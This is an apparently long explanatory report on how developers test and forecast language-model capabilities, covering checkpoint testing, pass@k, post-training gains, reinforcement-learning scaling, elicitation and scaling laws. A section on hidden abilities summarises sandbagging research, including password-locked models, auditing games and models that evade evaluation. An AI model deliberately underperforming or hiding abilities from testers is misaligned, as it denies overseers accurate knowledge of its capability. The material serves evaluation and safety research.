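A high probability for the right answer doesn't mean that the model would produce it. A wrong answer may be more probable, and in code a single wrong character can make a program fail while barely changing its probability. A smoother measure also doesn't remove every sudden jump. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) discuss an argument by Schaeffer and others that emergence is an effect of all-or-nothing scoring, but they still found jumps on MMLU and a test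 of common sense when they used the probability of the answer.

### Worked examples and repeated attempts

Testers can get a base model to answer questions by using a few-shot prompt, which consists of several solved problems followed by an unsolved one in the same format. A base model continues the text it is given, and the most natural continuation of this prompt is a solution.

In *No Second Run*, the same checkpoints scored differently on HumanEval depending on the format, and the best format changed during training, so the developers took each checkpoint's highest score. This is sensible for a safety test, which is meant to measure the best the model can do. But the highest of five noisy scores tends to be higher than the highest of two, so testers should try the same number of formats on every checkpoint they compare.

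*Every Activation Boosted* (2025), a report on the Ling 2.0 models, also describes how the developers chose benchmarks. They kept those whose scores were stable during training and whose rankings agreed with results after post-training. They adapted others with lightly worded instructions or fill-in-the-blank questions.

A base model may also solve a problem only occasionally. Testers can allow for this by giving it many attempts and calculating pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model makes *n* attempts at a problem and *c* of them are correct, the standard estimate, which Chen and others introduced in 2021, is

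pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no correct one. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts and gets 2 right. There are 252 ways to choose 5 of the 10 attempts, and 56 of them include only failures. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or about 78 percent, while pass@1 is only 20 percent. Testers then average the result over all the problems.

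Pass@1 and pass@*k* can differ greatly when successes are rare. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has a pass@1 of 1 percent and a pass@100 of about 63 percent. The gap matters because an attacker may be able to try many times and recognize a success, and because reinforcement learning can make a rare success common. Pass@*k* is useless for multiple-choice tests, because random guessing among four options gives a pass@10 of 94 percent.

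Yu and colleagues adapted the method to coding agents, for which even pass@*k* is normally near zero. They replayed successful runs by finished models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, running the task's tests after every change to the code, and called the first step at which the tests passed the "decisive step". They then gave a base model everything before that step and measured the bits per byte of the successful action. They also asked the model to pick that action out from among failed alternatives, and let it write its own continuation up to 32 times.

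The team tried this on ten base models and compared the results with the SWE-bench Verified scores of the models' post-trained versions. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. With tasks from a different coding benchmark, the correlations were 0.964 for bits per byte, 0.867 for the multiple-choice test and 0.951 for the repeated attempts. The correlation for HumanEval was −0.394. With ten models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance, but HumanEval clearly didn't help identify the better agents.

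Different companies had post-trained these models in different ways, which could have affected the ranking, so the team also fine-tuned three of the base models with a single recipe. The fine-tuned models solved 28.5, 53.1 and 61.2 percent of the tasks. All three tests had predicted this order when the team built the tests from one particular set of tasks. With other sets, some of the tests matched the order less closely.

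This method could be useful for cyber evaluations, where a program can also check whether an attack has worked. But it needs a successful run to start from. Testers could use a run from an older model, but would need a human expert's work for an attack that no model has managed. A checkpoint's success would also be weaker evidence of its ability than it seems, since the older model has already done most of the investigating.

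### A brief fine-tune before the test

All the methods so far work around the base model's inability to behave like an assistant. Testers can instead train a copy of the checkpoint on a small set of examples so that it behaves like one, then test the copy.

*On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that base models' scores on tests like MMLU correlate only weakly with how well the models later handle open-ended tasks. Predicting results on individual problems is also difficult. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) examined which problems two base models got better at after reinforcement learning. The best signal from the base model had a correlation with the improvement of only 0.36 for one model and 0.17 for the other. An existing post-trained version of the same model predicted the improvement better, but a new base model has no such version until someone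 makes one. The difficulty of predicting individual results is a problem for safety testers, who may care far more about one critical step in making a weapon than about an average score.

*No Second Run* tested a quick way of making one. The developers separately fine-tuned many checkpoints of their model on the same 6.3 billion tokens of math, science, code and instruction-following examples. One pass through these examples is about 0.05 percent of the 11.8 trillion pretraining tokens.

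Between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens of pretraining, the base model's average score stayed close to 61. The fine-tuned versions of these checkpoints improved, from 65.3 for the earliest to 66.8 for the latest. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion tokens, the base score was again roughly flat, while the fine-tuned score rose from 70.5 to 72.9. The two scores come from different sets of benchmarks, so only their trends are comparable. Someone watching only the base scores might have concluded that the model had stopped improving.

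The rank correlation between base and fine-tuned scores was 0.796 for 13 earlier checkpoints and 0.438 for 10 later ones. The lower correlation may reflect noise, because the ten later base scores all lay within 1.2 points of one another and small random changes could easily have shuffled their order. A better measure is how often the more heavily trained of two checkpoints scored higher. In the published figures for the ten later checkpoints, this happened in 29 of 45 pairs before fine-tuning and 43 of 45 after it. If the model really was improving throughout, the fine-tuned scores tracked that improvement much better than the base scores did. These results come from a single training run, and the developers didn't repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds.

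They also measured how quickly a model learns from fine-tuning. For most models, the score rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the amount of data:

*s*(*N*) = *b* + *k* log₁₀(*N*/*N*₀)

Here *b* is the score after the first amount of data, *N*₀, and *k* is the gain from each tenfold increase. Suppose one model starts at 40 and gains 10 points per tenfold increase, while another starts at 30 and gains 20. To reach 60, the first needs 100 times the initial data and the second only about 32 times. A tester who stopped after the first measurement would have wrongly judged the first model more worrying. The same calculation could roughly estimate how much data someone who stole a model's weights would need to reach a dangerous level, provided the line stayed straight that far.

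Fine-tuning may teach the model the ability that the testers mean to measure. Snell and colleagues leave open whether it brings out something already present or speeds up a change that more pretraining would have caused. For safety, this matters less than how much fine-tuning is needed. If a few hundred examples are enough to make a checkpoint dangerous, anyone who obtains the weights and the examples can make it dangerous too. The concern is stronger when the examples closely resemble the test, since a model can pick up tricks. One such trick, always giving the most common answer in the training examples, scores 2.6 percent on GSM8K.

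### Predicting an ability before it appears

Snell and colleagues used fine-tuning to look further ahead. They wanted to know whether a model that scores no better than chance on a task could be used to predict when a stronger model would begin to succeed.

The experiments used OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 or 13 billion parameters and public checkpoints. The four benchmarks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which tests whether a model can recognize grammatical sentences. With few-shot prompts, the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints scored at or near chance on all four, while the larger models began to succeed during training.

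When the researchers fine-tuned the checkpoints on a task, success began at a higher loss, that is, in weaker models. More examples moved the starting point further. They described performance with a line that stays flat until the loss *L* falls to a level *E* and then rises:

performance = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

*B* is the score at chance level and *A* is how steeply performance rises. The researchers fine-tuned the small model's checkpoints on different amounts of data, *D*, and fitted a curve for *E*: *E*(*D*) = *k* (log *D*)^α + *C*. They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples in a few-shot prompt to predict the loss at which a model would begin to succeed without fine-tuning. They checked this prediction against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models.

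All four predictions were within 0.1 of the true loss. By leaving out the later checkpoints, the researchers also found how early they could have predicted successfully. On MMLU, models trained with 4.3 times less computation than the first model to succeed were enough. The figures for GSM8K, CoLA and CommonsenseQA were 3.9, 2.3 and 1.9.

That is impressive for models that could hardly do the tasks, but it gives little warning. If a developer tests at every fourfold increase in compute, as Anthropic once promised to, a twofold warning could fall entirely between two tests. The margin of 0.1 is also larger than it sounds, because a small drop in loss can require a much larger model. In a separate experiment, Snell and colleagues predicted that Meta's LLaMA 2 would begin to succeed on APPS, a difficult coding benchmark, at a loss about 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter version. They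 estimated that this would take a model with about 325 billion parameters. Nobody could check the prediction because Meta had released no LLaMA 2 model of that size.

The researchers also warn that fine-tuning on one task may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. An agent carrying out a cyberattack would need to combine skills in this way.

### What developers disclose

Developers of open models have published most of the detailed evidence on checkpoints. The leading companies' system cards concentrate on the model they release.

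Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, states that the company generally tests several snapshots. It bases its decision on the candidates for release and on "trends observed during training". The explanation doesn't state how early the snapshots were, whether any came from pretraining, or what kind of trend would change the decision. The card's results are for the final snapshots unless it states otherwise. Some biological tests used an earlier version that hadn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic didn't directly compare this version with the final one but expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar.

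In its system card for Astra, OpenAI says it protected checkpoints with encryption and tighter access controls. For a virology test, it reports Astra's score of 55.8 percent and a higher score that counts refusals as correct, but no scores from earlier in training. Outsiders can't tell from this whether Astra's virology ability grew steadily or jumped.

Scores from earlier in training could also have helped with the refusals. On another biology test in the same card, Astra scored 63 percent, or 90 percent with refusals counted as correct. The alarm level was 80 percent, so whether Astra reached it depended on how it would have answered the questions it refused. A checkpoint from before safety training would have refused far less, though testers would have had to allow for anything the model learned later.

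In April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum gave one reason for the companies' caution. Some developers were exploring whether they could test a snapshot close to the final model and then use automated measurements to confirm that later changes stayed small, but the Forum described such techniques as "not yet reliable". This unreliability justifies testing the final model again. It is a weaker reason for withholding the earlier scores, because publishing them would let outsiders judge how reliable the techniques are.

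### Warnings and reassurance

A dangerous result from a checkpoint deserves much more weight than a harmless one. If a half-trained model breaks into a well-protected test system, and the testers have ruled out a fault in the test, then the model already has that ability, and so would anyone who stole the weights that day. The developer can tighten security for the rest of the run without waiting to see how much stronger the final model is.

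A failure supports a much narrower conclusion. Suppose a checkpoint fails at an attack in all of 100 independent attempts. Its true success rate could still be as high as 3 percent, because a model with that rate has about a 5 percent chance of failing 100 times in a row. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. These figures apply only if the attacker uses the same prompts and tools as the testers and nobody trains the model further.

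Comparing runs is easier, since some errors affect every model in the same way. If two runs are at the same stage and the testers use the same methods, they can reasonably use a clear difference in bits per byte, or in scores after a brief fine-tune, to decide which to examine first. The ranking does not show whether either model is below a capability threshold. To establish that, testers need to test the model after post-training, with the tools and computing time its users will have.

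## What post-training adds and how testers find a model's full ability

A model's score at the end of pretraining can be a poor guide to its score on release, because a little extra training or a few tools sometimes add as much ability as a far larger pretraining run. In 2023, researchers fine-tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. The resulting model, Toolformer, beat GPT-3 on tests of math and factual knowledge, although GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much computation to train. The fine-tuning used about 0.1 percent as much computation as the smaller model's pretraining.

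### How scores rise after pretraining

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) collected Toolformer and other examples of what they called post-training enhancements. Some of the largest gains came from fine-tuning on better data. Standard software for cleaning web text often strips out mathematical symbols, so the developers of the Minerva model prepared scientific papers with the symbols intact. After fine-tuning on these papers, a version with 8 billion parameters beat an ordinary model with 540 billion on a hard math benchmark.

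A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. One scaffold, LATS, has the model propose several next steps, run the code it has written, reflect on what failed and continue from the most promising attempt. With LATS, GPT-3.5 beat the much larger GPT-4, which had only an ordinary prompt with examples, on the HumanEval programming test. GPT-3.5's weights hadn't changed, but it used about 80 times as much computation per problem.

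Developers can also use extra computation to make more attempts. A 300-million-parameter version of the coding model AlphaCode beat a 9-billion-parameter version when the smaller one wrote a million candidate programs per problem and the larger one wrote a thousand. This worked because each problem came with example tests that could eliminate most of the bad programs. Extra attempts help much less if nobody can tell which one is right.

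These methods often work better on stronger models. Small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools, and asking a model to reason step by step usually helped large models more than small ones. So a scaffold that doesn't improve an early checkpoint's results may still improve the final model's.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a math test and ten on a biology test may represent very different amounts of progress. To compare enhancements, Davidson and colleagues converted each improvement into the amount of additional pretraining that would have had the same effect. They called this the compute-equivalent gain, and defined it in four steps:

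1. Measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of compute *C*, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute *C*′ that a model without the enhancement would need to match the second score.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

One of their examples is a verifier, a model that picks the best of many proposed solutions to a math problem. When researchers trained the verifier on human judgments of each reasoning step instead of only the final answer, the score rose by 8 percentage points. Without this change, using about 200 times as much pretraining compute raised the score by 20 points, from 52 to 72 percent. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the better verifier improved the score as much as multiplying pretraining compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

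The table shows some of their other estimates. Most are lower bounds, because the enhanced model beat a larger one by an unknown margin.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of pretraining | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | More than 20 on facts, math and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Step-by-step reasoning prompt | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
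| LATS scaffold | More than 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 times |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | More than 26 on a math benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training to follow instructions | More than 3,900 at following instructions; none on many other language tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements studied helped more than a fivefold increase in pretraining would, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training. Many people who could never afford to pretrain a frontier model could afford this fine-tuning.

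The individual numbers are less reliable than the general picture. Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's papers, whose authors had reasons to choose benchmarks that made their methods look good. An enormous gain can also mean that pretraining hardly helps with the task. The straight-line method gave a gain of 1.2 million on one benchmark for Minerva combined with a majority vote among its answers, and Davidson's team thought some of these estimates implausibly high. The ratio has no meaning for tasks that a model can't do at any size without a scaffold, which include many agent tasks.

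Testers also can't simply multiply the gains, because enhancements that help with the same task probably overlap. For the same reason, the figures from 2023 don't apply to current models. A model that already writes a long chain of thought gains little from a prompt asking for one.

### The curve of reinforcement learning

Developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning since then. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, note that OpenAI used more than ten times as much of it for its o3 model as for o1. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) studying how scores rise during this stage, and found that an S-shaped curve described them well:

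*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)ᴮ)

*R*(*C*) is the success rate after an amount of compute *C*, *R*₀ is the starting rate and *A* is the ceiling that the curve approaches. *M* is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose a model starts at 20 percent and has a ceiling of 60 percent, with *M* at 10,000 GPU-hours and *B* at 2. After 2,500 hours it scores about 22 percent, so a tester might conclude that the training is hardly working. It reaches 40 percent after 10,000 hours and about 58 percent after 40,000.

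Khatri and colleagues combined the best methods they found into a recipe called ScaleRL and used it to train an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. They generally excluded about the first 1,500 GPU-hours from their fits because including them made the results less stable, so a developer can't expect a useful forecast from the start of a run.

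The ceiling depends on the training method. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. Allowing longer chains of thought and processing more problems in each batch both slowed progress at first but led to a higher ceiling. A tester who compares two runs early on may therefore misjudge which model will become more capable.

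These predictions were for math problems drawn from the same collection as the training problems. In a harder test, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two runs, continued the runs to step 350, and checked the predictions on other benchmarks too. The curves predicted math and average scores well but were less reliable for coding and planning. Tests of dangerous abilities will often be more like the coding and planning benchmarks, since a developer is unlikely to have trained the model on problems from the same collection as the test.

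### Whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities

If reinforcement learning only makes a model's rare successes more common, testers could learn a lot about the trained model's abilities before that training starts. They could give the base model each problem a thousand times. If it never solved a problem, it probably wouldn't solve it after reinforcement learning either.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) presented evidence for roughly this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on math, coding and visual problems, using pass@*k*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one math benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved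 about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version within 128 attempts.

The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could solve. On the two problems the researchers examined in detail, the base model also gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the base model's answers to 25 school math questions that it rarely got right. For 24 of them, at least one answer had sound reasoning. However, a model that learned from a stronger model's written solutions could solve problems that its base model couldn't.

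*What Broke & Why* calls a similar result on a 14-billion-parameter model "decisive". After training, single-attempt accuracy rose by 2.1 points, while the share of problems solved within 64 attempts fell from 66.7 to 63.3 percent. That decline could be a difference of one problem, since the percentages would fit a test of 30 problems on which the base model solved 20 and the trained model 19.

One objection to Yue and colleagues concerns their measure. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a version of pass@*k* that also accounts for whether the reasoning is correct, and argues that reinforcement learning does encourage correct reasoning. Another objection is that the training was too short. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a project that trained a small model for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of reasoning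 tasks and found solution strategies beyond those of the base model.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both single-attempt scores and pass@256 for three model families. The method gives the model guidance from a teacher on problems near or beyond its limit, then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what it has learned. The teacher's role weakens this as evidence against Yue and colleagues, who had already found that a model can learn new things from a teacher. But the distinction between teacher guidance and reinforcement learning hardly matters to a safety tester, because developers can combine the two.

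The October 2026 experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that what post-training adds depends on the task, the base model and the training data. In math, they usually found the pattern that Yue and colleagues described. On a planning task called BoxNet, however, a model trained only on math problems improved from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024 attempts. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the 48,000 math problems reversed the direction of the change on a coding benchmark.

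They also found that the trained model used fewer different strategies per question than the base model, but 12.7 percent of its answers used one that was absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This doesn't prove that the strategies were new, because a strategy that a base model uses 1 percent of the time has an 85 percent chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

The BoxNet result shows that even a thousand attempts by a base model don't set a reliable upper limit on what it will do after training. Reliability also matters more than the debate might suggest. A model that has a 50 percent chance of succeeding at each step of a 20-step attack completes the whole attack about once in a million attempts. At 95 percent per step, it succeeds about 36 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning could therefore make this model dangerous just by making it more reliable at steps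 it can already do.

### Learning to combine skills

An attack also requires a model to combine its skills, and experiments on this have produced mixed results. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate math skills but left out every problem that needed both. The models became good at each skill but mostly failed to combine them. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of smaller problems, in which each answer fed into the next. Reinforcement learning on longer chains brought large improvements if the model had seen two-part chains during fine-tuning, but no improvement if it had seen none, even though it had the individual skills.

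Training on combined problems seems to help with longer combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) tested models on problems made of three linked parts. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69 percent when its training included two-part problems and 40 percent when it didn't. Three larger models gained between 10 and 27 points. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used a number puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, their models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had practised with, as well as puzzles with unfamiliar structures.

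These tasks are small and artificial, but they give testers a reason to ask, before testing an agent, whether its developer trained it on software tasks with many linked steps. If so, the agent may manage longer chains than any it practised, and testing each skill separately would miss this.

### How testers look for the full ability

Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's full ability in a test. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tries to approximate what the attacker in its threat model could get from the model. Its testers use the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds, and a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. They adapt the effort to the access attackers are likely to have. For example, if OpenAI plans to publish the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model.

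Microsoft's methods include fine-tuning the model on the ability being tested, improving prompts automatically, using groups of cooperating agents, and adding whatever tools raise performance most. Microsoft also extrapolates from the resources its testers used to those the relevant attackers would have. This is sensible because a test team may have two weeks while a government's hackers have a year, but someone still has to guess how much the extra time would achieve.

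Matching the test to the planned access works only if nobody gets more access than planned. A company may skip fine-tuning in its tests because customers can't fine-tune the model, but a thief who steals the weights can. Testers who skip fine-tuning are therefore relying on the company's security, and they should state that assumption when they report their results.

Testing several snapshots also helps, because a snapshot from before safety training refuses fewer requests, while the latest may be better at using tools. A cautious tester would take the highest result for each ability, after allowing for noise.

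### Experiments with hidden abilities

Testers usually don't know a model's true ability, so they can't tell how much their methods have missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by hiding an ability they know the model has. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password.

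Fine-tuning on a few high-quality examples was often enough to recover a model's full ability. It could also unlock abilities that the examples didn't cover. When the researchers could score answers but had no good examples, reinforcement learning often worked too, though less reliably. Testing frontier models is harder when there are no good examples, and nobody can write good examples of an attack that is beyond the best human experts.

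In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had one team train some models to underperform under certain conditions and another team try to identify them. The second team couldn't do so reliably. Further training on a single correct example restored the hidden performance, but it sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so testers can recover an ability without being able to tell whether the model was hiding it.

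The models in both experiments underperformed because researchers had trained them to. A model might also learn to underperform without anyone intending it, for instance if its training rewarded behavior that depended on low scores in certain tests. Such a model might resist fine-tuning in ways that the models in these experiments didn't, so the success of fine-tuning here is only partly reassuring.

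OpenAI's Preparedness Framework offers two responses to sandbagging. Testers can use an elicitation method that overcomes it, or they can replace the measured score with a cautious estimate of the highest score the model might have achieved. The estimate is easy to make for refusals, because testers can count every refused question as correct, as OpenAI did in some of its tests of Astra. It is harder to make for deliberate mistakes, because they look like ordinary ones.

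OpenAI also includes this behavior in the loss-of-control tiers of its Frontier Governance Framework. A Tier 1 model may subtly underperform when someone instructs it to, and a Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection across various evaluation methods. Evaluations are difficult to use for placing a model in Tier 2 because the ability that defines the tier makes them unreliable.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

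OpenAI carried out its most detailed published elicitation exercise before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that anyone could download and modify, in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to find out how dangerous the larger model could become. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

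The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, starting from a nearly finished checkpoint and using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software.

Training for the biology version included web browsing and specialist data. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the biology version beat the human expert baseline of about 20 percent. It still scored below the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. In separate tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, its average was similar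 to o3's.

The cybersecurity version trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a program or decodes data to find a hidden piece of text. Its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Cyber training had less hidden ability to reveal, because the original model never refused these tasks. Browsing didn't help much either, and the model didn't try it in 74 percent of cases.

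More computing time helped little. Taking the most common of many answers didn't improve the biology scores, and letting the model choose among several possible next steps helped only slightly in cybersecurity. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but would risk being discovered on someone else's live system.

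According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group concluded from this work that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI also found that other open models already scored about as well on most of the biology tests, and it released the weights.

The study is much better evidence than a test of the released version alone, particularly in biology, where refusals hid so much of the model's ability. The comparison with other open models was also stricter than necessary, because the researchers didn't fine-tune the competitors. But they warned that a series of open releases could push the frontier to High or Critical even if no single release added much.

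The cybersecurity result is less reassuring over the long term. Most failures involved poor time management, trouble using tools, or giving up on promising approaches too soon. Better scaffolds can reduce such problems, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that theirs were simple. They also had limited training data, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. OpenAI can't withdraw the weights it released in 2025, and anyone with a copy can run them with scaffolds built in 2026.

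### Why one test gives only a lower bound

OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. A finished model's failure is no more conclusive than a checkpoint's, because someone may later find a better prompt or scaffold.

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues similarly recommended that testers use the best enhancements available and that developers add a safety buffer for enhancements that don't exist yet. OpenAI plans to track new elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations as needed.

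A company can't judge whether a model is safe enough from a lower bound alone, because the model's true ability could be slightly higher or far higher. It also needs an estimate of the gap. Davidson and colleagues suggested tracking how much the best enhancements add from year to year and studying whether their combined effect has a limit. The results would help developers set a buffer.

OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that the model had. A company that follows this rule has a reason to improve its elicitation, because a weak test that finds nothing isn't enough to keep a model in a lower category.

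## Forecasting what a model will be able to do

A test can only measure a model that already exists. If a developer needs six months to build stronger security, it has to estimate what its next model will be able to do before anyone can test it.

Developers can forecast a model's loss quite well and its score on a familiar benchmark less well. Forecasts of dangerous abilities are the least reliable and the hardest to check.

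### Predicting the loss

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to its size, its training data or the computation used to train it. Researchers fit the formula to small, cheap models and then extend it to a larger one. The most widely used version is

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the data grows. *E* is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. Some loss would remain because nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose next.

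Training takes about 6*ND* operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade a bigger model against more data. With the best split, the formula simplifies to

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *aC*^−*b*

where *C* is compute. Every tenfold increase in compute removes the same share of the loss above *E*. Suppose *E* is 1.6 and a model trained with 10²¹ operations has a loss of 2.4, which is 0.8 above the minimum. If *b* is 0.15, each tenfold increase multiplies that excess by 0.71. The loss falls to about 2.17 at 10²² operations and 2.00 at 10²³.

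OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of this kind. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained in the same way with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. It then predicted GPT-4's final loss on a set of its own code that wasn't in the training data, without using any partial results from the run. The prediction was very accurate, but outsiders can't repeat the calculation because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much compute it used.

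Results from small models can be misleading, however. In 2020, Kaplan and others concluded that developers should increase model size much faster than data, and several early language models had too little training data as a result. Two years later, Hoffmann and others found that both should grow at the same rate.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the trouble with small-scale laws to poor tuning. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested the laws on models with 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings (such as the learning rate) at each size, they couldn't fit a usable law. With 64 combinations they could fit a law, but it extrapolated poorly. With 256 it was accurate. Larger models are less sensitive to these settings.

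A forecast's accuracy also depends on the method used. *Meta Models* (2026) compares how well several methods predict the final loss of the seven largest runs in Delphi, an open series of 88 training runs. The largest run used 333 times as much compute as any run in the fitting data. The standard formula was off by 0.149 on average, the Delphi team's own earlier forecast by 0.018, and a neural network that learned to correct the formula's errors by 0.009. The two smaller errors are well within the 0.1 margin that Snell and colleagues achieved when they predicted where an ability would begin, but the standard formula's error exceeds it.

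### From loss to success on a task

A safety team wants to know how often a model will complete a task, and no safety framework sets a capability threshold at a particular loss. Predicting the success rate from the loss is harder than predicting the loss itself.

For GPT-4, OpenAI also predicted the pass rate on HumanEval, the set of short programming problems, from models trained with at most one thousandth of the compute. It used the formula

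−mean[log(pass rate)] = α*C*^−*k*

The left side is the average, over the problems, of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. The constants α and *k* are positive. As compute grows, the right side approaches 0 and the pass rate approaches 100 percent.

Suppose all the problems are equally hard, and the pass rate is 2 percent at 10²¹ operations and 8 percent at 10²². Then −ln(pass rate) falls from 3.91 to 2.53, so a tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 0.65. After three more tenfold increases it would be 0.68, so the formula predicts a pass rate of about 51 percent at 10²⁵.

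This forecast is very sensitive to the multiplier. It rises to about 58 percent with a multiplier of 0.60 and drops to about 42 percent with 0.70. The testers would have calculated those multipliers if they had measured 9.6 or 6.5 percent, respectively, at 10²² instead of 8 percent. With 500 attempts, the 95 percent margin of error around 8 percent is about 2.4 points, so either result could easily occur by chance.

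OpenAI registered its predictions of GPT-4's HumanEval performance before the model had finished training. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one OpenAI showed, and almost as good for most of the others. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

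The method has a serious limitation for safety work. OpenAI applied the formula only to problems that every model in the comparison had solved at least once in many attempts. If small models lack a dangerous ability, researchers have no pass rate to extrapolate.

A clear trend can also reverse. OpenAI's example is Hindsight Neglect, a task that asks whether a bet was worth taking. A bet with a 90 percent chance of losing $100 and a 10 percent chance of winning $10 is bad even if it wins. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the worked examples in the prompt include only good bets that won and bad bets that lost, so a model may learn to judge a bet by its outcome. Earlier models did worse on this task as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a forecast extrapolated from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

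### How often task trends hold

Task forecasts can fail in ways other than reversals of this kind. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined how scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study changed as the loss fell. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39 percent). On the other 28, they fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to follow, or showed no trend.

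Small differences between experiments also changed the trends. On CommonsenseQA, scores followed a clean trend in one study but moved up and down in another that used fewer answer choices per question. Lourie and colleagues also compared models trained on two web datasets. Which dataset seemed better for a question-answering test depended on whether they measured the loss on web pages or on computer code.

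The 39 percent figure probably understates what a forecaster could achieve, because the researchers counted a sudden S-shaped rise as irregular, and a forecaster with enough data could fit an S-curve to it. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) supports the idea that irregular trends still contain useful information. It describes a neural network that learned from the past scores of public models instead of using a set formula. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for S-curves. Still, a safety team shouldn't assume that a dangerous ability will follow a trend just because the model's loss does.

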